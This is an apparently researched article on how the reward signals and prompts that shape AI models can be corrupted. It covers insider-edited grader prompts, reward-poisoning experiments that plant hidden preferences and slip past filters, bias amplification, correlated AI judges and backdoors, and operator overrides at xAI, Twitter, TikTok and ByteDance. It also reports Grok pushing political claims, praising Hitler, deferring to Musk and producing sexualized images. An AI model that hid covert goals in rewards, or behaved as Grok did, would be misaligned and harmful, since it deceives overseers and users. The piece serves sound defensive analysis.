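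Privacy protections can make an attack harder to trace. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback apart from the user's account. Staff who discovered one poisoned rating might therefore be unable to find others from the same person, even though the companies keep the data for three to five years. A developer could avoid this conflict by applying caps before removing the user's identity, or by replacing the identity with a random code that still links one person's ratings, but neither company describes using either method.

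OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and Cursor mention no rate limits, per-user caps or reputation scores for feedback in the policies and posts discussed here. They may use such measures without announcing them, partly because an attacker could use a published cap to work out how many accounts to open.

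## AI graders and the people who write their rules

Developers can rely less on labelers and users by having an AI model score the answers. The grader applies the same instructions to every answer and can score far more answers than people could read. Using a grader also concentrates control. Reversing an ordinary preference in the earlier pool of 500 labelers took 167 dishonest people, whereas one person who can edit a grader's prompt, the written instructions it receives with each answer, can change every score in a training run.

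In 2022 the rewards for InstructGPT still came from about 40 contractors. A year later Anthropic began training Claude with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they record the decision once, in a document, an answer key or an automatic test, and a machine applies it many thousands of times.

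### One graded training step

Suppose a user asks how to fix a leaking faucet and the model writes four answers. The training program sends each answer to the grader with a rubric, and the grader returns scores of 6, 5, 5 and 4. In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a score counts only in comparison with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

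The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the fourth less likely, and has almost no effect on the other two.

Now suppose someone adds a line to the grader's prompt that awards two extra points for recommending a particular chain of plumbers. Only the fourth answer recommends that chain, so the scores become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the advantages become 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training makes the worst answer more likely, although nobody has edited a label, a reward weight or the model itself.

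If all four answers had recommended the chain, or none had, the extra line would have changed nothing, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them. A covert criterion therefore works only on prompts where some answers meet it and others don't. An insider who edits the grader may also have to influence which prompts the model trains on.

### Two governing documents

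Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which anyone may copy for any purpose, mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, with fixed rules for a few especially dangerous cases. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI reorganized it around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that a model's instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It still consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character.

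Amanda Askell was the primary author of Anthropic's document and wrote most of it, according to the authorship note reproduced in Currier (2026). Many other people and several Claude models contributed. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback, but it didn't identify in its announcement who approves changes.

OpenAI spreads the work more widely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have written parts of the text, that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. It doesn't name these stakeholders or say how many must agree. This process should make it harder for one employee to add a self-serving sentence unnoticed. It offers less protection against the company's interests, since everyone who approves the text works there. According to the October announcement,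 as relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

Anthropic's constitution has a documented influence on the reward signal. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, and all other training should be consistent with it. Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on the results. Changing a sentence in the constitution could therefore change the rankings and, as a result, the next model. Some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit the constitution.

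OpenAI describes a looser connection between the Spec and training. It trains models toward the Spec and tests them against it, but calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is mainly for people to read. Different kinds of behavior need different training techniques. After the October update, OpenAI said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

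When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behavior or the Spec. Allowing either correction is sensible because a written rule can be wrong, but it also gives someone who has skewed a reward a second way to succeed, by persuading colleagues that the Spec is out of date.

Publishing these documents lets outsiders find such changes and object to them. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Spec and noticed that OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. This change may make little practical difference.

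### The prompts beneath the documents

The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, and a grader has to give each answer a numerical score. Someone must decide which passages the grader is given, how many points each requirement is worth and what happens when two requirements conflict. Those decisions belong in the grader's prompt, but neither company includes such a prompt in its account of its governing document.

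Other unpublished material may also affect how a grader applies the published document. Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and says they should never conflict with the constitution. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, warned that the public version "may not include every detail". OpenAI later added that the Spec doesn't cover every internal policy distinction or the whole training process. There are good reasons to leave out technical details that change often, but a line favoring a particular business, such as a chain of plumbers, could also be left out as a detail.

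A reward can also conflict with the developer's written rules. The thumbs-up reward used to train GPT-4o favored flattery, which OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged.

Grader prompts are also less likely to leak than a constitution. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts this as the background to the official release. Weiss could extract the text because Claude had learned it. A model trained with a separate grader normally receives only the scores, so it can't learn the grader's prompt.

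Outsiders can instead test the finished model. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It should reveal a broad departure from the Spec, but it would probably miss a preference for one plumbing brand unless one of the scenarios involved plumbing.

### An insider's grader

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested what an attacker with access to the grader could achieve. The work came from LASR Labs, a research programme in London, with a co-author at Google DeepMind. The imagined attacker is an employee who can edit the training data or the grader's prompt, or a misaligned AI model that the developer uses as a grader. The attacker must hide its own goal inside a training run that has a legitimate purpose.

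In the experiment, the legitimate purpose was to make Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, give shorter answers. The covert purpose was to make it favor the United Kingdom in some runs and turkeys, the birds, in others. Three graders scored each answer:

- A fixed formula gave full marks for answers up to a certain length, then lowered the score steadily to −1.
- An AI grader gave up to +1 for praise of the target, down to −1 for hostility, and 0 if the answer didn't mention it.
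- Another AI grader rewarded coherent writing, to stop the model from drifting into nonsense.

Most prompts give a model no reason to mention turkeys. The second grader would give every answer to these prompts a 0 and so have no effect, as in the faucet example. The experimenters therefore replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited a mention of turkeys, such as a question about the best brand of British shortbread.

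Replacing 25% of the prompts, or 125, was enough. Before training, Gemma chose the target over an alternative in about 20% of 50 questions. After 120 training steps, it did so more than 40% of the time for both targets, which met the experimenters' definition of success. On a second measure, which asked for the model's favorite animal or country in a single word, the reward attack had a clear effect for turkeys but not for the United Kingdom.

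Draganov and colleagues also tried to plant the same preferences by fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They told a copy of Gemma to love the target, had it write short answers to 10,000 ordinary requests, and removed any answer that openly mentioned the target. One of the remaining answers evaluated an argument about public education with only "Strong argument." Training on such answers still made Gemma favor the target, but only when they made up 75% of the data, or 7,500 altered examples. By comparison, the attacker who also controlled the grader used 125 altered prompts.

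All the attacks lowered Gemma's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Draganov and colleagues had tried to preserve general ability so that a developer would not notice the attacks. A loss this large would probably lead a commercial developer to investigate. Some of it may come from training for brevity, and a developer might accept that in exchange for shorter answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one reward can serve two purposes than that a developer would miss the second purpose.

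### How well the filters worked

The experimenters then played the defender, who knows that the run is supposed to shorten answers but doesn't know the attacker's goal. They tried three filters on the prompts before training. The first used GPT-5-mini to find suspicious themes and flag the prompts that fitted them. A word filter flagged prompts containing words much more common than in a clean dataset, and a topic filter flagged prompts that resembled each other more than they resembled clean ones. For comparison, the experimenters also removed 10% of the prompts at random.

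The table shows the percentage of altered prompts that each method removed. In the last column, the attacker took prompts from an ordinary public dataset instead of writing new ones.

| Method | Turkeys, 25% of prompts altered | United Kingdom, 25% altered | United Kingdom, 50% altered, existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Word filter | 32% | 11% | 6% |
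| Topic filter | 68% | 6% | 11% |

The topic filter caught about 85 of the 125 turkey prompts, which reduced their share of the data from 25% to about 10%. It caught only seven or eight of the 125 British prompts, leaving their share at about 24%, probably because British subjects are common in ordinary data. In the clean dataset, 2.2% of samples mentioned the United Kingdom and 0.1% mentioned turkeys. An insider who wanted to promote a large country or a famous company would have the same advantage.

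No filter caught more than 16% of the altered examples in the fine-tuning data, and filtering didn't noticeably weaken the attack. The reward attacks did become weaker after filtering, but for the United Kingdom attacks the filters did no better overall than random removal. Random removal shouldn't help, because it leaves the proportion of altered prompts about the same, so Draganov and colleagues can't rule out that these attacks failed through chance variation between training runs. The filters did consistently better than random removal only against the turkey attack.

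The filters can also raise false alarms. The experimenters tested them on a legitimate dataset of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. The word filter, set to flag 10% of clean data, flagged 77.6% of this dataset. A developer who trusted the filter would have discarded most of the safety training data. Draganov and colleagues say their study covers a narrow part of the problem, with two targets, one legitimate goal and defenses that only examine datasets.

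None of these defenses involved checking the grader. A colleague who opened the second grader's prompt would have seen immediately that it scored affection for turkeys. A careful insider would hide the preference in a long rubric, but a second person who read every change to the grader would still be more likely to find it than a filter that isn't applied to the grader.

### A bias carried by the model's own answers

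An honest grader with sensible instructions can still reward a hidden bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trace this to two features of learning from comparisons. A preference label records which answer was better but not why, and the model being trained writes both answers. If its good answers usually praise Nike and its poor ones don't, a grader that judges only quality will keep choosing the ones that praise Nike.

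Hahm and colleagues built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it to respond to prompts containing a common two-word phrase by alternating between good answers that included the word "AI" and poor answers that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

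In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people judged the answers in a separate survey, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 disfavored the word, choosing the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to favor the word, and scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

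Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Direct Preference Optimization had the same effect. Quality rose along with the bias, so a developer who measured only quality would have considered the training a success.

The bias also grew without any further training when the experimenters had the model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. In a version that didn't need the two-word phrase, 45.4% of single answers contained the word. If every such answer beat every other answer, choosing the better of two would raise the share to

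1 − (1 − 0.454)² ≈ 70%

The measured share was 65.0%, and it reached 97.2% with 16 answers to choose from. This method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and a tendency toward self-preservation.

The bias grew even when Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models to judge the answers. All four reward models they tried preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar, but the bias still grew because the better answers from the model being trained were the ones that contained the word. The effect disappeared only when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Even a slight difference in quality raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2%.

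An attacker who could influence the example answers used in early training might exploit this link between quality and bias. A data vendor could write excellent answers that mention a client and mediocre ones that don't. Honest graders would then prefer the answers that mention the client, leaving no false labels to find. The tampered comparisons can also spread the bias to other models, though less strongly. When the experimenters used them to train two models without that link, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

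The defenses that reduced the bias also reduced the quality of the answers. With one specialized reward model, the share of biased answers peaked at 59%, but the trained model beat its starting version only 64% of the time. With another, the share reached 100%, and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round but also lowered the quality of the answers. Hahm and colleagues also propose a test that checks whether a model's answers to the same prompt form two distinct clusters, with the biased cluster scoring higher. Its false-positive rate was 56%, too high for practical use.

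The experimenters deliberately created the link between bias and quality. They say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training, and they describe no case in a commercial model.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer worried about a biased grader might ask a second AI model to check it, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 160,800 human comparisons and two independently trained judges, a small open reward model and GPT-4 Turbo.

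The reward model contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs, even though it had been trained on those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. The two figures would have been about the same if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. A check by GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have confirmed many of the reward model's disagreements with people. Some of those disagreements may have been human errors, since Revel and colleagues found that many came from ambiguous comparisons. The models are also old by current standards.

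Newer judges from competing companies also agree fairly well. Hahm and colleagues measured agreement of 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro when judging pairs of answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on full rankings was weaker. These figures can't show whether the models agree because they judge well or because they share biases, since the calculation includes no human verdicts.

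A judge may also favor answers from models related to it. This would matter for Anthropic, which can train future versions of Claude on rankings made by Claude, and for DeepSeek, whose V4 model judged its own answers during training. Neither *SEAL* nor *Alignment Tampering* measures this favoritism. Without a direct test, a developer can't tell whether its grader is rewarding better answers or just answers from related models. Such a test would collect answers that people rate as equally good from several model families, then count how often each judge chose answers from its own family.

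Stronger evidence shows that related models can pass on preferences without anyone noticing. In *Insider Training*, one copy of Gemma wrote short answers that made another copy favor the United Kingdom, even though the answers never openly referred to the country. A developer that uses one generation of a model to write training data for the next could pass on a preference that appears in no constitution, rubric or prompt.

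### Whether fixed rules close the way in

Some researchers expect automatic checks to avoid these problems. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments for this reason. They say it scores answers with a fixed rule, such as whether the result is correct, and argue that without outside preference labels, an attacker has "no injection surface" at this stage.

Nobody can flip a preference label that the developer never collects. But this protection comes from the fixed scoring rule, not from the training algorithm GRPO, which uses whatever scores it receives. Draganov and colleagues used GRPO in their reward attack, with scores from two AI graders and a fixed formula for length.

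People write fixed rules too. Suppose a model answers a tax question 16 times, 15 times correctly and once incorrectly, but whoever wrote the answer key marked the wrong answer as correct. The wrong answer scores 1 and the others score 0. The GRPO formula then gives the wrong answer an advantage of 3.87 and each correct answer −0.26, so training pushes the wrong answer up 15 times as hard as it pushes any single correct one down. The rarer the rewarded answer, the larger this ratio, as long as the answer appears at least once.

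Honest labels on similar answers usually weaken the effect of a false preference label. But an answer key has only one entry per question, so other labelers can't outvote the person who wrote it. Correct entries for related questions would partly offset a false one, but they might not help with an obscure tax rule that appears only once.

The effects of poisoned data from earlier training stages can also survive. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, honest preference training switched off a backdoor that poisoned refusals had created. A reward for correct mathematics gives the model no reason to refuse a harmful request, so a developer that replaced preference training with such rewards might leave the backdoor active. A fixed rule could reinforce a bias in the way *Alignment Tampering* describes. If a model's working programs nearly always used one company's software and its faulty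 ones didn't, a test that checked only whether the program ran would reward using that software.

Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge one exception. They assume that a single trusted operator runs the training, but Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen poisoned GRPO in a decentralized system, where untrusted computers wrote some of the answers.

Fixed rules have an important advantage over human preferences and AI graders, because another person can check them. An accountant can look up the tax rule, and an engineer can rerun a test and get the same result. This check is possible only if the developer lets someone other than the author see the answer key before training begins.

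## Operator overrides: when owners and staff bypass the ordinary signal

An operator override is a change that a system's owner or staff make to replace, reweight or bypass the ordinary signal. Having a second person check the answer key does little good if someone can change the key, or the finished product, afterwards. Companies need some overrides, for example to withdraw a model that has started to behave dangerously. Much of the public evidence about questionable overrides concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 xAI twice blamed an unapproved edit for problems with Grok, and Musk publicly promised to change answers he disliked.

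### Where an override acts

New instructions to labelers take effect earliest, before anyone has made a preference label, while a new reward weight takes effect in the next training run. Both change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so undoing either change means restoring an older model or training again.

A manual ranking boost acts after a recommender has scored the posts. Suppose the scoring model gives one post 0.004 and the top post 0.9. If an engineer multiplies the lower score by 1,000, it becomes 4 and that post moves to the top, although the scoring model hasn't changed. Removing the multiplier may not fully restore the old order, because the model may have trained on the clicks the post received while it was at the top.

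Instructions added at deployment act last, usually through the system prompt. A system-prompt edit changes a model's behavior without changing its reward. The chance of a given answer can be written as

P(answer | system prompt, question; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. Reinforcement learning changes θ. A prompt edit leaves θ, every label and every reward weight as they were, and deleting it brings back the old behavior in the next conversation. The edit can still reach the parameters indirectly if the developer later trains on answers written under it.

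Prompt edits matter here because they involve the same staff and the same review process as changes to the reward, so a company that can't stop one employee from rewriting a prompt probably can't stop one from changing a reward weight. Prompt edits are also easier to catch, because users may notice a strange prompt within hours, while a changed reward weight has no effect until the company has trained and released another model.

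### Two unapproved edits to Grok

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that critics saw this as reputation management, especially since Grok was permissive about most other subjects, including dangerous ones.

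In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, as saying that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He concluded that the system was working as it should. It did work in that users could read the prompt and found the problem quickly, but it had also let one person change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner.

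A week earlier, after Grok answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, Babuschkin called the answer a terrible failure and said xAI had patched it. Both that patch and the later change spared Musk and Trump embarrassment, but a developer has good reason to stop a chatbot from recommending anyone's execution.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone made the next unapproved edit, changing the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as business software. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the edit violated company policy and that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes.

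xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The company didn't name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, but a chatbot's account of its own company's staff is not evidence.

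### The owner's complaints

Musk intervened publicly in Grok's answers in the summer of 2025. The public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his.

To test how far such changes went, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok using the different system prompts xAI had used over time. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when using the May 16 prompt. In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised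 a fix. By July 6, xAI had instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and with that prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

By July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. The prompts had large effects, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

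The reporters could reproduce these shifts by swapping prompts, so xAI wouldn't have needed to retrain Grok to cause them. A business version of Grok without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The reporters can't establish from this test who ordered each change, though it is hard to doubt Musk's influence on the changes he publicly promised.

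Other edits concerned which sources Grok should trust. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 8, the day the article appeared, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X.

xAI attributed those posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had accidentally brought back a set of retired instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The Decoder instead links the posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect. Both may have contributed, and xAI later changed course more than once, bringing back a prompt on July 15 that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

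On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI adapts for its products. In the same post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he promised that the next foundation model would be much better. In June he had proposed using Grok to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge and then retraining on the result. Outsiders would find that kind of change much harder to trace than an edited prompt.

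Grok 4, released that July, sometimes consulted Musk's views without being instructed to. It searched for his opinion when asked about US immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* notes that the system prompt called for sources representing all parties.

xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. That may stop the searches, but a prompt edit can't remove whatever tendency training had left in the model. Nothing in xAI's explanation indicates that anyone had rewarded deference to Musk.

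### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI has published prompts, but not always the ones that were running. Its explanation of the July failure quoted a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. That line was missing from the history of published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Staff were updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. He also relayed a report that the most expensive version of Grok wouldn't reveal its prompt, though he later noted that this might be a display fault.

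The record had improved by November. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and the reply bot on X, while Google DeepMind and Meta offered no such transparency for Gemini and Llama. But the institute's list of published prompts doesn't include those for Grok's "companions", chatbots with invented personalities. Washington Post reporters found the companion prompts in the website's source code. One told a companion named Ani to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to act extremely jealous (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*).

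The promised checks on employees are harder to assess, because a published prompt does not include the names of the people who approved it. The July failure suggests a possible gap. A change to other software brought back the retired instructions, so a rule that covered only edits to the prompt might not have applied.

The July posts continued for 16 hours despite monitoring. The team on duty either failed to notice them or lacked the authority to stop the bot. A more serious failure followed after xAI built its image-editing tools into X in December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or about three a second. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

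The company had warning in June 2025, when a post about Grok undressing women in photos drew more than 27 million views. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal images, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that when hostile prompts caused faults, the company fixed them immediately.

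Two Democratic attorneys general have sued several of Musk's companies (Scripps News (2026), *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk, xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, under state consumer protection law (Willis (2026), *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). If xAI deliberately built a mode for producing nudity, as the suits allege, better monitoring would not have addressed the main problem.

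### Instructions to xAI's labelers

The public rarely sees labeling guides, although system prompts can leak to users. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's internal training documents told its labelers, called AI tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" in Grok's answers. Such a rule can skew the reward even if every labeler follows it honestly.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI later changed how it handled sexual material. In the spring of 2025, the company asked its human data team to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would encounter disturbing content. Three people said xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching Grok how to produce it. Two people said the rule had changed by summer. One, who worked with the image generator, was told that labeling AI-made nude images of people was fine. Another said the audio team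 regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

The difference matters because comparing two explicit images creates a preference label, which skipping them would not. The labels can't record that the model should have refused unless the form has an option for rejecting both images. The person working on images estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, but nobody has published an experiment linking that rate to the new rule.

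Musk was often at xAI's offices during this period. Two people said he championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok, in meeting after meeting. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report that the measure became a training reward or that Musk personally changed the labeling rules. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk, said he often showed her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically blunt. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the reporters' detailed request for comment.

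xAI also changed who did the labeling. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team while continuing to hire specialists in fields such as medicine and finance (Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*). Replacing generalists with specialists may improve labels on technical subjects, but it also changes whose judgments the reward model learns from, even if the written instructions stay the same.

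Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives for proper safety testing and fired Kim just before he was due to present on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If Kim is right, even an owner's safety order may not reach the people doing the training.

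### Boosts and weights in social feeds

In February 2023, a post about the Super Bowl by Elon Musk, the owner of Twitter (now X), got about 9 million views, while one by President Biden got about 29 million. The newsletter Platformer reported that some 80 engineers then worked on the problem, and that Twitter began multiplying the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Platformer's sources said Twitter later lowered the factor but kept the boost. Musk said a technical fault had kept up to 95% of his posts from being delivered. Repairing such a fault would have been legitimate, but it wouldn't require a multiplier for one account.

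When Twitter published part of its code the next month, readers found a label marking Musk's posts. Twitter said it used the label to gather statistics, and removed it. In 2024 the Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% after mid-July, more than views of the other accounts they studied. Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, which could account for some of the increase. Without X's unpublished ranking models, outsiders can't rule out a boost today.

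TikTok staff could make chosen videos popular through a practice they called heating. Forbes reported in January 2023, citing internal documents, that heated videos accounted for about 1 to 2% of daily views and carried no label disclosing the boost. Staff used heating to attract celebrities and brands, and some employees used it improperly for their own accounts or those of people close to them. TikTok replied that only a few people in the United States could approve promotion there, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in users' feeds.

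The company's figure and the one in the documents measure different things. If both described the same feed and counted distinct videos, 0.002% of the videos would receive at least 1% of the views, which is at least 500 times their proportional share. In January 2026 a new joint venture, in which TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance kept just under 20%, took responsibility for retraining the recommender for American users. The venture presumably also controls any heating that remains in the American feed.

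Facebook changed its ranking weights openly within the company but did not tell users. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news.

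Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. The company told The Post it was working to reduce the spread of content that created negative experiences. In January 2025 its parent, Meta, announced another centrally chosen change, an end to its special limits on political posts.

None of these three cases is known to have involved reinforcement learning in the feed itself, though Facebook used it to decide when to send notifications. Twitter and Facebook ranked posts by predicted reactions, with staff setting the weights. ByteDance's published account of its Monolith recommender describes continually training a prediction model on new user behavior. xAI did use large-scale reinforcement learning to train Grok 3 and Grok 4, but the prompt edits bypassed that training.

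### The intern at ByteDance

Insiders can also attack training directly. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with a research team's model training. The company said it had dismissed the intern in August. It said the sabotage did not affect its commercial products or large language models, and that rumors of 8,000 affected processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated. In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

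*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on hidden backdoors, discusses the ByteDance case alongside those of insiders at Tesla, Google and Yahoo whom employers or prosecutors accused of stealing secrets. It describes the alleged conduct at ByteDance as code manipulation and unauthorized modifications, and concludes that even junior insiders could pose a substantial threat to AI models.

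The ByteDance case is good evidence that a person with ordinary access can damage training at a large company. It is much weaker evidence that such a person can steer a model, since ByteDance did not accuse the intern of trying to make a model favor anyone. Sabotage may also be easier to notice than steering, because researchers investigate when a training run fails but have less reason to investigate one that succeeds with a slightly altered reward.

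### Legitimate and illegitimate overrides

A ban on overrides would have prevented staff from stopping Grok's antisemitic posts. A useful test must distinguish emergency action from manipulation without relying on people's stated motives, and four properties of an override can help.

Authority depends on whether the person had the right to make that particular change. An engineer on night duty may need the power to switch a bot off without anyone else's approval, but not the power to give it a new political instruction. Disclosure means the operator tells the people who rely on the system about the change soon enough for the information to be useful. A record lets someone else establish later who changed what, when and why. Reversibility requires a saved earlier version and, for a temporary measure, an expiry date that applies unless someone renews it.

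| Override | Authority | Disclosure | Public record | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI disables the Grok bot, July 2025 | Company decision | Public, with a later explanation | Time and stated cause | Complete |
| Instruction to ignore critical sources, February 2025 | None, according to xAI | Users found it | Wording, but no name | xAI deleted the line |
| South Africa instruction, May 2025 | None; someone bypassed review | xAI explained after users noticed | Time, but no name | xAI removed it |
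| Boost for Musk's posts, 2023 | The owner's | Platformer's sources revealed it | No official account of the boost | Factor lowered, according to Platformer |
| TikTok heating | Authorized staff, some of whom misused it | No label on the videos | None for individual videos | Boost can end, but the views remain |
| Sabotage at ByteDance | None | Company statement after rumors spread | Few details | Researchers can repeat runs but not recover the time |

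Staff should have the most latitude when they roll back to an approved version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, because a rollback adds no new preference. A safety fix does add one, so if staff have to act before a review, someone else should examine the change soon afterwards and be able to cancel it. The reviewer would probably keep the death-penalty patch but should cancel the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk.

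Authority is the weakest of the four tests when the owner makes the change. Musk was entitled to direct xAI's product, he announced the change to Grok's answer about Western civilization, and staff could have reversed it. But a user who hadn't seen his post would have had no reason to suspect that the answer reflected his objection. xAI advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". With a notice beside the answer, that user would have known whose judgment it was.

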